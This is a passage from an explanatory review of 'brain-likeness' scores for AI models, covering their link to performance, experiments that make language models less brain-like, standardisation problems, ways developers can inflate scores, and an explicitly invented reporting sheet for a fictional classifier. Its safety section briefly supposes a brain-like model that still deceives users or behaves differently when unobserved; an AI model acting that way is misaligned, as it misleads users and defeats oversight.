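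Brain scores followed formal competence more closely than functional competence. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, brain scores peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, then levelled off or declined, while functional competence kept improving. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores at first, but this link faded once the models predicted words better than people do.

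When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from every model, model size did not reliably predict brain scores either. Without this control, a larger model can score higher just because it gives the regression more inputs.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* reports that brain-likeness rises before performance does during training, and suggests that it may be a necessary step towards greater capability. This order is consistent with what AlKhamissi and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. An early rise also wouldn't help a developer forecast what a model will eventually be able to do. In AlKhamissi and colleagues' study, the brain-likeness score leveled off in the first few percent of training and depended little on model size, so it would not have identified the three smallest models, which never got above chance on many of the functional tests.

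A more specific measure than the ordinary brain score may track performance better. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) measures how much better a model predicts activity in the left half of the brain, where most people's language regions are, than in the right. This difference grew suddenly at around 10 billion training tokens, just as the model mastered formal tests. The ordinary brain score had started to rise earlier. This may be because subtracting one hemisphere's score from the other's removes the effect of incidental features that help predict both.

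### Why the studies disagree

The studies compare different models with different brain data:

| Study | Models | Brain data and measure | Relationship with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment between Brains and AI* | 594 vision and 36 language models | Human fMRI across the cortex, CKA | Positive (0.53 and 0.89) |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 vision models | Resting-state networks, graph statistics | Weakly positive, not significant |
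| Linsley and colleagues | Hundreds of public vision models | Macaque IT cortex, encoding model | Positive, then negative |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Over 600 vision models trained for the study | Four macaque visual areas, encoding model | Positive, then flat |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | 8 language models during training | Human language network, encoding model | Positive, then fades |

Studies disagree partly because they test different ranges of models. Suppose five models have accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and brain scores of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.47 and 0.44. The overall correlation is 0.71, even though brain scores fall as accuracy rises among the best three. A study that includes many weak models will therefore tend to report a positive correlation, while one limited to strong models may find no correlation or a negative one.

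This can't be the whole explanation for vision, because the trend line in the 630-model study still slopes upwards between about 74% and 90% accuracy, past the point where Linsley and colleagues saw the relationship reverse. The measure or the brain region must also matter.

When AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models random sequences of tokens instead of the sentences that people had read, CKA scores stayed about the same, and untrained models scored higher than trained ones. They concluded that CKA was unsuitable for their language datasets. CKA may work better in the 630-model study, which used recordings from people looking at photographs. Still, the study's correlation of 0.89 would be more convincing if an encoding model gave a similar figure.

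Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, show how much brain-likeness depends on the brain region measured. They trained versions of the vision model DINOv3 that differed in size, amount of training or type of image. The average brain score rose only from 0.096 in the smallest of four models to 0.107 in the largest, which has about fifty times as many parameters. Most of this gain was in frontal regions far from the visual cortex. Early visual areas also reached half of their final score sooner in training than frontal areas. Brain-likeness could therefore appear to level off in a study of early visual cortex but still be rising in a study of the whole brain.

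The type of training image also mattered. The highest brain scores came from the largest models trained on the most photographs of the kind people take, rather than satellite or microscope images. A model could interpret satellite images very well and still get a low brain score, because its training images look nothing like what people see.

### Making a language model less brain-like

None of these correlations shows whether brain-likeness helps a model perform well. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested this by making language models worse at predicting brain activity and checking which other abilities they lost. They used BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with fMRI recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio programme.

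They added a small linear component, called a head, that learns to predict brain activity from the model's activations. Normally, training would also adjust the model to help the head. Merlin and Toneva reversed that signal, so that the model changed in whatever way made the head's predictions worse. At the same time, they kept training the model on the text of the stories to preserve its language ability. In simplified form, each training step changes the model's weights $\theta$ by

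$$\Delta\theta \propto -\,0.1\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{text}}}{\partial \theta} + 10\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{brain}}}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the model's error in predicting words and $L_{\text{brain}}$ is the head's error in predicting the brain. The minus sign reduces the first error and the plus sign increases the second.

For comparison, Merlin and Toneva put copies of each model through the same procedure with the brain images in shuffled order. These "brain-preserving" models kept their ability to predict brain activity. They compared a misaligned model with a brain-preserving one only if the misaligned model predicted brain activity significantly worse and the two models' errors on text from held-out parts of the stories did not differ significantly.

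They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering grammar, meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. Overall, the brain-preserving models scored higher significantly more often. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama but just missed significance for GPT-2 on Harry Potter (p = 0.055). For GPT-2 on the radio stories, where the procedure removed less of the match with the brain, the results were inconsistent.

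### Whether the control rules out collateral damage

Both groups had the same extra training on the same stories, with the same reversed signal, so the shuffled control rules out the training and the reversal themselves as explanations for the difference. But shuffled brain images have no consistent relationship to the text, so the head has little to learn from them and the reversed signal is mostly noise. With the real images, the signal removes any text features that help predict brain activity, including features that are not specific to brains.

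For instance, two of the 200 tasks are to determine from the model's activations how long a sentence is and whether its subject is animate. Both features can help predict brain activity, and removing them from the activations will make both tasks harder. The same would happen if the researchers removed them using labels on the text instead of brain data.

The design of the tests makes this more likely. In most of these tasks, researchers train a small classifier on the model's activations and check whether it can recover a property of the sentence. This measures what information is easy to read from the activations, which is what the procedure changed. A model could do worse on such tests and still write equally good answers.

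A stricter control would remove an equally predictable signal that did not come from a brain, such as artificial recordings generated from simple features of the text. If removing that signal reduced the models' ability as much, the damage would come from losing information about the text. The experiment shows that language models need some of the information that brain activity also reflects, but not that they need to represent it as a brain does.

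Merlin and Toneva also trained "brain-tuned" models to predict brain activity better, and these beat the brain-preserving models in every setting. However, the brain-tuned models differed both in using real recordings and in lacking the reversed signal, which might do some harm even with shuffled data. Compared with the original models, which had no extra training, the brain-tuned models did better in most settings and worse in some. Rahbar trained language models toward real and shuffled fMRI responses and found no gain in grammar.

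In vision, making models more brain-like has slightly reduced their accuracy. *Multimodal Scaling Laws* trained image classifiers on brain recordings and labelled photographs together. One small vision transformer's average brain score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Accuracy fell with all six sets of recordings used for training. A check with shuffled recordings confirmed that the gain in brain score came from the real data, but the gain was very small. For the largest of the five models tested, the score rose from 0.539 to 0.547.

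### Robustness

A robust model keeps working when its inputs are unusual or when somebody has altered them to fool it. If brain-likeness were specifically related to robustness, it should predict accuracy on difficult pictures better than accuracy on ordinary ones. The correlations across the 594 vision models in *Alignment between Brains and AI* show no sign of this:

| Test pictures | Correlation with brain-likeness |
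|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 0.53 |
| Photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong (ImageNet-A) | 0.46 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions (ImageNet-R) | 0.52 |
| Sketches | 0.53 |

Models that do well on ordinary photographs tend to do well on other kinds of images too, such as sketches, so these correlations may just reflect general ability. A better test would compare models that are equally accurate on ordinary photographs and check whether the more brain-like ones do better on sketches.

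Brain-likeness is more strongly linked to adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures altered to fool it. Networks trained this way have higher reverse predictivity, and Linsley and colleagues found a similar result when they studied which parts of a picture networks use. They had people highlight the parts of photographs that mattered for recognising an object, then compared these with the parts that most influenced each network's answer. An adversarially trained network matched people best, capturing about half of the variation in what they highlighted. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

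Gokce and Schrimpf also found that brain scores rose when they gave networks further adversarial training. But the scores followed the curve relating brain score to computation that they had already fitted to ordinary networks. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra training itself, regardless of the images used.

These results show that making a network more robust can make it more brain-like. An evaluator needs to know whether making a network more brain-like can also make it more robust, and there is some evidence that it can. Joel Dapello and colleagues found that image classifiers resisted alterations better when images first passed through a simulation of the early visual area V1. In later work, they trained networks to resemble recordings from macaque IT cortex, and these networks were also harder to fool. The simulated V1 includes random noise like that of real neurons,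 though, and noise alone can make a network harder to fool.

Linsley and colleagues trained networks to rely on the parts of pictures that people had highlighted. These "harmonized" networks responded to adversarial alterations more like people do and predicted IT neurons better. The training used no brain recordings, so the brain score and the response to alterations could both have improved because the networks had learned to use the right part of the picture. An evaluator who wants to know whether a classifier relies on watermarks can check this directly by comparing maps of what it relies on with the maps people made. Unlike a brain score, these maps also show which part of which picture caused the problem.

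The large 2026 study of training on brain recordings mainly reports brain scores and accuracy on ordinary pictures, so it doesn't settle whether brain data make a model robust. To show that they do, researchers would need to compare two models that are equally accurate on ordinary pictures, one trained on real recordings and the other on shuffled ones.

### Safety

Merlin and Toneva note that some researchers hope more brain-like models will also be safer, and cite *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues that proposes, among other things, training AI systems on brain data. The hope is reasonable, because a model that represented situations as people do might also generalise from instructions as people do, and so surprise them less often. But Merlin and Toneva tested only linguistic ability, not safety.

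One team tried to improve the moral judgement of four text classifiers from the BERT family by training them on brain data. The data were fMRI recordings of people who had read and rated short scenarios about moral and immoral actions. The team trained the classifiers to predict activity in 1,024 brain regions and to answer questions from ETHICS, a dataset about whether actions are acceptable. Adding the brain data gave no consistent improvement over training on ETHICS alone. The largest gain in accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

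The models' brain scores did not rise significantly either, so the experiment can't show whether greater brain-likeness improves moral judgement. A better result on ETHICS would have shown only that a model identifies wrongdoing more reliably. A model can correctly label an action as wrong and still do it or help somebody else do it.

Neither experiment tested whether more brain-like models are more honest, refuse dangerous requests more reliably, treat different groups of people more fairly, accept correction, or behave the same way when they have no reason to think anyone is checking. The results therefore give an evaluator no reason to treat a high brain score as evidence of any of these properties.

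Some brain-likeness scores may not reflect the training that matters most for safety. Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests mainly after pretraining, but Chen and colleagues' organisational score hardly differed between base models and their chat versions. The CKA scores in the 630-model study did change with later training, but the researchers compared them with ability tests and people's preferences between chatbots, neither of which measures safety.

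A model that matched human brains perfectly might still be unsafe, because people lie, hold prejudices and sometimes hurt one another. A dishonest person's language network responds to a story much as an honest person's does, so a model could fall well within the human range on a measure of that response and still deceive its users.

A good model of the brain could also help someone manipulate people, because it can predict how they will respond. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes an experiment in which researchers used a GPT-based encoding model to choose sentences that would strongly activate or suppress the language network. The sentences had the predicted effect in new volunteers. The effect depended mostly on how surprising and well formed the sentences were, which is very different from changing anyone's beliefs.

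Merlin and Toneva's method could provide more direct evidence. Researchers could take a chatbot that already refuses harmful requests, make one copy more brain-like and another less so, and run safety tests on both. They would also need to test control copies trained on shuffled brain data and on non-brain signals from the same text. If the more brain-like copy were consistently more honest or harder to misuse than all the other copies, brain-likeness would have some value as a safety measure.

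## What would have to be standardised first

Before computing a brain-likeness score, an evaluator has to choose the brains, regions, stimuli, model layer, similarity measure, data split, ceiling and controls, and published studies make different choices. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) cites two findings that show how much such choices vary in brain imaging. In a survey of 241 fMRI studies, almost every study processed its data differently. When seventy teams received the same dataset and nine hypotheses, they used seventy different workflows and reported different results. Brain-likeness scores are subject to all of this variation, and also vary with the choices made about the model.

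### Whose brains

The studies behind brain-likeness scores range from two macaques to 1,042 resting volunteers. With few brains, many models are effectively tied. Höfling and colleagues repeatedly resampled their ten volunteers to see how much the top model's average score depended on who was in the group, and treated every model whose average fell within the resulting 95% interval as equivalent to the winner. Most visual regions had several such models. They included V-JEPA 2, which learns from video, CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and a model that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes. The order of these three could change with ten other volunteers.

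Species and recording method also need to appear next to the score. The macaque data on Brain-Score average neural firing over a tenth of a second, while fMRI adds up activity over seconds, including signals that later areas send back to earlier ones. A network without feedback could therefore do better on the macaque data for reasons unrelated to the species. Language recordings can only come from people, so there is no choice of species.

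Averaging over many people reduces noise but can hide real differences between them. Thobani and colleagues note that the estimated number of neurons in the neocortex varies between people by up to a factor of two, and that even the number of functionally identified brain areas can vary. Researchers should publish a score for each person as well as the average.

### Atlases and network names

An atlas determines which pieces of cortex count as one region or network. Chen and colleagues combined two atlases. One follows the folds of the cortex and, after further splitting, gave them 136 regions. The other defines the seven functional networks. The borders don't coincide, so they assigned each region to the network with the highest Dice coefficient, a standard measure of overlap:

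$$\mathrm{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Here $|A|$ is the size of the region, $|B|$ the size of the network and $|A \cap B|$ the size of their overlap. Because the network's size is in the denominator, this rule favours small networks. Suppose 6 of a region's 10 square centimetres lie in a network that covers 200, and the other 4 lie in a network that covers 50. The coefficients are 0.06 and 0.13, so the region goes to the smaller network, although most of it lies in the larger one. Assigning each region to the network that contains most of it would give the opposite answer and change the brain graphs used to score every attention head.

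The names of the networks vary too. Chen and colleagues call two of the seven networks "ventral attention" and "frontoparietal". *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses the same seven-network division but calls these two "salience/ventral attention" and "control". A reader comparing the two papers might think these were different networks.

Neuroscientists have been trying to fix this. In 2020 the Organization for Human Brain Mapping endorsed a workgroup on network names, which surveyed researchers about the labels they use. A few familiar names, such as the default mode network, dominated the answers, but respondents disagreed about many others. Lucina Uddin and colleagues published the results in 2023 with minimal reporting guidelines, but did not impose a single naming scheme. Some of the open questions are about the brain itself, such as how many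 networks to distinguish and how to treat people whose networks differ from the average. Until researchers settle them, a brain-likeness study should name its atlas and version, publish the map of its regions, and repeat the analysis with a second atlas.

### What the brain and the model receive

A monkey sees a picture at a certain size, but a network receives only a grid of pixels. To compare them, researchers have to assume how much of the visual field the grid covers. Djambazovska (2023), in *Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision*, varied this assumption and found that networks best predicted activity in macaque inferior temporal cortex at 7 to 11 degrees, roughly the width of a fist at arm's length. The match was also best for objects shown without a background, and worse for objects in scenes where they didn't belong. Two laboratories that made different choices about size or background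 could therefore get different scores from the same network and the same monkey.

More stimuli will not necessarily solve the problem. Khaous and Wisniewski studied speech models instead of brains, because for vowels they could work out the right answer independently. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract place each vowel on a plane, and a good model should arrange the vowels similarly. Across fifteen languages, pretrained speech models did this better than simple descriptions of the sound spectrum, by 0.0545 on an RSA score. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, changed the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, while going from five vowels to 28 changed it by only 0.005.

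These results may not apply to brain recordings, and the rankings of models held up under the changes that Khaous and Wisniewski made, although the rankings of languages did not. Still, even with ten thousand photographs, a brain benchmark could give a misleading answer if they were the wrong photographs.

The type of input can affect a brain-likeness score more than the choice of model. Zhang and colleagues scored seven "omni" models, which process video, sound and text together, on fMRI recordings of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*. Given all three inputs, the models scored between 0.337 and 0.381. The top model scored 0.250 with text alone. That drop of 0.131 is about three times the difference between the best and worst models.

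### Where to look inside the model

Most networks have dozens of layers, and researchers usually report the one that best matches the brain. For all seven omni models, the best of the layers that Zhang and colleagues compared was a quarter to halfway through the network. Using only the last layer would have given lower scores and perhaps a different ranking of the models. Picking the best layer is reasonable if researchers pick it on separate data, as Höfling and colleagues did, and say how many layers they tried. For language models, they also have to say which token they read, because that choice alone can reverse a comparison between two types of model.

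Organisational scores have a similar problem, because a model has several patterns of organisation that researchers could compare with a brain. Chen and colleagues built a graph inside each attention head, whereas Li and colleagues linked the heads to one another in two ways, which need not produce the same pattern. Functional links are based on shared activity, while structural links come from the weights and measure how strongly an earlier head writes into the directions that a later head reads.

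### When measures disagree

A recent review counted well over 30 similarity measures in use, according to Alex Williams in The Transmitter. The choice of measure matters because they do not all rank models alike, as Höfling and colleagues note, citing Soni and colleagues (2024). *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* compared 69 neural and behavioural measures across 80 models and found an average correlation of only 0.198 between them.

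DINOv2 illustrates the disagreement. Chen and colleagues put this vision model in their least brain-like cluster, and at their stricter threshold not one of its heads matched a brain network. Its response similarity is less clear:

- *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) gives scores for high-level visual cortex. Three versions of DINOv2 explained 10% to 15% of the variance, compared with 17% to 19% for three EfficientNets, an older family of image classifiers.
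- *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) uses DINOv2 to predict brain responses precisely because earlier work had found its representations similar to the brain's.
- In *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), a system that combines DINOv2 with a transformer predicts fMRI responses better than the paper's own linear models do. But the transformer may deserve much of the credit.

DINOv2's response similarity therefore looks average or slightly below average, and far less unusual than its organisational score. A fair comparison would use the same recordings and the same linear map for DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

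Researchers have tested the measures themselves to find the best one, but have reached different conclusions. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) finds that stricter measures are better at separating families of models, but simulations by Thobani and colleagues counted against a very strict one. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues judge measures by how well they reflect the anatomy of the cortex, and favour those that compare responses directly over those that compare distances between responses.

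*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) offers probably the most useful criterion for an evaluator, which is that a good measure should show internal differences between models that behave differently. The paper calls it an open question which measures do this reliably. Williams recommends reporting several measures because they capture different aspects of a system. This is sensible if the evaluator names the measures in advance, because otherwise a developer can compute many scores and publish only the best.

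### Splits, ceilings and controls

Even with one agreed measure, the same data can support different conclusions. A shuffled data split can reverse the ranking of a model's layers. A model may pass Höfling and colleagues' pairwise baseline but fall well short of their group-average baseline. Feather and colleagues criticise common benchmarks for using different kinds of ceiling, so "80% of the ceiling" on one is not comparable with 80% on another.

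Khaous and Wisniewski's scale for vowels offers a way to make such numbers easier to read. Pretrained speech models scored 0.90 out of a possible 1, which sounds impressive until one learns that untrained networks scored 0.50 and simple spectral features 0.85. They therefore express every effect as a share of the distance between the untrained networks and a perfect match. A brain score could use the same idea, with the brain-to-brain baseline at the top:

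$$\text{anchored score} = \frac{s_{\text{model}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}{s_{\text{brain-to-brain}} - s_{\text{untrained}}}$$

A trained model's brain-likeness score can be placed on a scale that runs from the untrained model's score to the similarity between brains. Its position shows how far training has moved the model towards that similarity. The position is only as reliable as the two endpoints, so researchers would have to publish both along with the trained model's score.

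### Raising a score without becoming more brain-like

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), by Cloos and colleagues, tests similarity measures by starting with random data and adjusting it directly to raise its similarity to neural recordings. High scores did not guarantee that the data encoded task-relevant information in the way the neurons did, especially with CKA. No single value marked a good score across measures and datasets.

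The arithmetic of CKA explains much of this. Suppose a fake model copies the $k$ most prominent dimensions of a brain's activity perfectly and contains nothing else. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along dimension $i$, its score is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i^2}}$$

Squaring the variances gives the largest dimensions most of the weight. For a brain area with 1,000 dimensions whose variances fall off as $1/i$, roughly as in mouse visual cortex, the results are:

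| Dimensions copied | Share of the brain's variance | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.97 |

A system that reproduces ten dimensions out of a thousand thus scores within 0.03 of perfect. Khaous and Wisniewski also cite Davari and colleagues (2023), who shifted a network's CKA to arbitrary values without materially changing what the network computes.

The organisational score has a simpler loophole. It sums the scores of the heads, so a developer could duplicate every head with a positive score and halve the output of both copies. The model would give the same answers, but its score would rise. Averaging over heads would not close the loophole. If a model has one head at +1 and one at −1, duplicating the first raises the average from 0 to 0.33.

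Training a model towards brain data can be legitimate. Dapello and colleagues made networks harder to fool using CKA with neural recordings as a training target, according to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. But once a developer has trained on a score, a high value is weak evidence of anything else. Rahbar more than tripled a language model's CKA by training on it, and scrambled brain data produced most of the increase.

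### Combining scores into one number

A composite score requires further choices. Rajesh, Jacob and Arun (2024), in *Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks*, tested vision networks for 15 effects known from psychology and neuroscience. One is mirror confusion, in which people confuse an image with its left-right reflection more than with its top-bottom reflection. Another is the Thatcher effect, in which people easily notice distorted features in an upright face but often miss them when the face is upside down.

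Each effect gets a strength between −1 and 1. A positive value means that the network shows the effect, and a negative value means that it shows the opposite. The Brain Property Match (BPM) combines them:

$$\mathrm{BPM} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_i D_i} \qquad D_i = \begin{cases} |b_i - m_i| & \text{if } m_i > 0 \\ b_i + \lambda\,|m_i| & \text{if } m_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Here $b_i$ is the strength of the effect in people or monkeys, $m_i$ is its strength in the network, and $\lambda = 2$ doubles the penalty for an effect in the wrong direction. If the biological value is 0.1, a network at 0.3 has a distance of 0.2 and one at −0.1 has a distance of 0.3, although both differ from 0.1 by 0.2. Rajesh and colleagues argue that the first network is qualitatively right and needs only small changes, while the second shows the effect in reverse.

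That is a reasonable argument for the penalty, but the choice of rule matters a lot for some of the 32 networks:

| Network | Rank by BPM | Rank by number of effects present | Rank by plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneCORnet-S, which begins with a simulated V1 | 1 | 19 | 4 |
| Inception v3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A vision transformer trained on faces | 7 | 1 | 14 |
| Swin-L | 18 | 3 | 24 |
| DeiT-B | 28 | 6 | 27 |

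VOneCORnet-S is the most brain-like network in the study under one rule, scoring 0.1390 against 0.1389 for Inception v3, but under another rule it ranks below more than half of the networks.

Rajesh and colleagues got similar rankings with other values of $\lambda$, but they warn against optimising BPM directly. The penalty is ad hoc, and an effect that is weak in the brain may matter more for real-world vision than a strong one. A developer who raised BPM by concentrating on the largest effects could neglect a smaller one that matters more. The separate effects are more informative than the total. For example, none of the vision transformers trained on standard photographs of objects followed Weber's law, under which a change is noticeable only if it is large enough relative to the starting value. Someone who wants a model to compare sizes as people do could test for Weber's law directly.

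### Stable rankings are not enough

If researchers agreed on every choice described so far, their scores might be highly repeatable, as they were in Zhang and colleagues' study of the seven omni models. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the encoding model separately to each of the four people, the omni models' rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.958 between pairs of people.

Zhang and colleagues also mapped how well each model predicted each of 1,000 patches of cortex. The maps from different models had an average correlation of 0.987, so the models nearly always predicted the same patches well. This could be at least partly because some patches give a cleaner signal than others, and every model will predict those better. The maps show raw correlations, not divided by each patch's noise ceiling, so they may reflect the scanner and the sitcom more than any of the models.

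A single pattern accounted for 87.8% of the differences left after subtracting the map that all seven models shared, and the models differed mainly in how strongly they showed it. Their scores did not track their results on three tests of ability. Two versions of the same model, one trained to reason at length and the other to follow instructions, had scores that differed by 0.00002. Brain scores would not help an evaluator choose between those two versions, even if researchers scanned more people.

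In the same study, Zhang and colleagues gave three of the models seven small add-on modules, one for each brain network, and trained each module on questions about the scenes that had most engaged its network in the viewers. Accuracy rose on all five public benchmarks for all three models, and was higher than with randomly initialised modules in 14 of the 15 cases. But the random modules had skipped the first stage of training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to train modules on the same questions, grouped in a way unrelated to the brain, to show that the brain networks made the difference.

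### Closed models and public test data

Computing any of these scores requires a model's activations or weights. Many commercial developers offer their most capable models only through an interface that returns finished answers, so outsiders cannot score them. Zhang and colleagues used one such model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to check their questions, but did not include it among the seven models they scored.

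There are ways around this, each with a drawback. The developer could run the test and publish the result, but outsiders would have to take it on trust. An auditor could run the code inside the developer's systems. Or researchers could score an open model from the same family, but they would then need evidence that the result carries over to the larger one. In every case, the report should identify the version of the model that was tested, because the score applies to that version.

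Public recordings create the opposite difficulty, since developers can train on the test data. The Algonauts 2025 challenge deals with this by withholding the brain responses used for testing. Entrants submit predictions for films unlike those in the training data, and the organisers score them. Someone who submitted many slightly different versions could still take the lead by luck when margins are small. On November 10, 2026, Zhang and colleagues' entry ranked first of 27 on the public leaderboard with a correlation of 0.2551, only 0.0018 ahead of the next. It came first for two of the four people and second for the other two. Organisers can reduce the role of luck by limiting the number of submissions and recording new brain data for a final test. The leaderboard also ranks whole prediction systems, some of which combine several models, so a high rank is little evidence about any single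 model in the system.

### What explainability rules ask for

Even a well-standardised brain score would have to help someone answer a question about the model. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification published in 2025, describes what different groups, including developers, users and policymakers, may want explained about an AI system, and which methods could help at each stage of the system's life. It offers guidance but doesn't set a pass mark. A brain score might help a researcher who wants to know how a training method changed a model's representations, but it would not help a user who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer.

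The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known limitations. People affected by certain high-risk decisions can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could not explain a loan refusal by reporting that its model has a brain score of 0.36, because the score is the same for every applicant, including those who got the loan.

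A brain score would fit best in the technical documentation the Act requires. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must document how they evaluated them and what they found, and they could add a brain score to those results. This would help with record-keeping but wouldn't explain a decision. If disabling a brain-matched component caused a specific failure, reporting that could be more useful, because it could alert deployers to a limitation. The Act's duties to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, or to mark artificial images, don't concern what happens inside the model.

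### A minimum reporting sheet

The illustrative sheet below shows what a reader would need to interpret one score. Halden-2 is an invented image classifier, and all the results are made up.

| Item | Entry for Halden-2 |
|---|---|
| Question, fixed before testing | Does one layer carry the information found in high-level visual cortex? |
| Model | Halden-2, version 2.1, as released; the auditor read the activations directly |
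| Brain data used in training | None, according to the developer |
| Brains | Fifteen adults, fMRI; individual scores from 0.29 to 0.42 |
| Region and atlas | Ventral visual cortex; atlas version and region map published |
| Stimuli | 1,000 photographs of objects in ordinary scenes, 8 degrees wide |
| Part of the model | Layer 9 of 12, chosen on 200 of the photographs; all 12 layers tried |
| Measure | Ridge regression, correlation averaged over voxels |
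| Split | 600 photographs to fit the map, 200 to test it; no scene appears in both sets |
| Raw score | 0.36 (95% interval across people: 0.34 to 0.38) |
| Noise ceiling | 0.60, from repeated presentations to the same person |
| Score relative to the ceiling | 60% of the maximum correlation; 36% of the explainable variance |
| Brain-to-brain baseline | 0.42, corrected for noise in the predicting brain |
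| Controls | Untrained copy 0.18; simple image features 0.21; shuffled responses 0.00 |
| Anchored score | (0.36 − 0.18) / (0.42 − 0.18) = 75% |
| Second measure, named in advance | Corrected CKA: 0.22, against 0.41 between two people |
| Other reasonable choices | Scores from 0.31 to 0.37 with a second atlas and neighbouring layers; rank from 3rd to 8th of 12 models |
| Combined score | None; each measure reported separately |
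| Link to behaviour | Not tested; nobody has disabled the units that predict the brain |
| Claim the results support | "Layer 9 predicts these responses better than an untrained copy or simple image features do." |
| Claims they do not support | That Halden-2 sees as people do, or that it is robust, safe or explainable |
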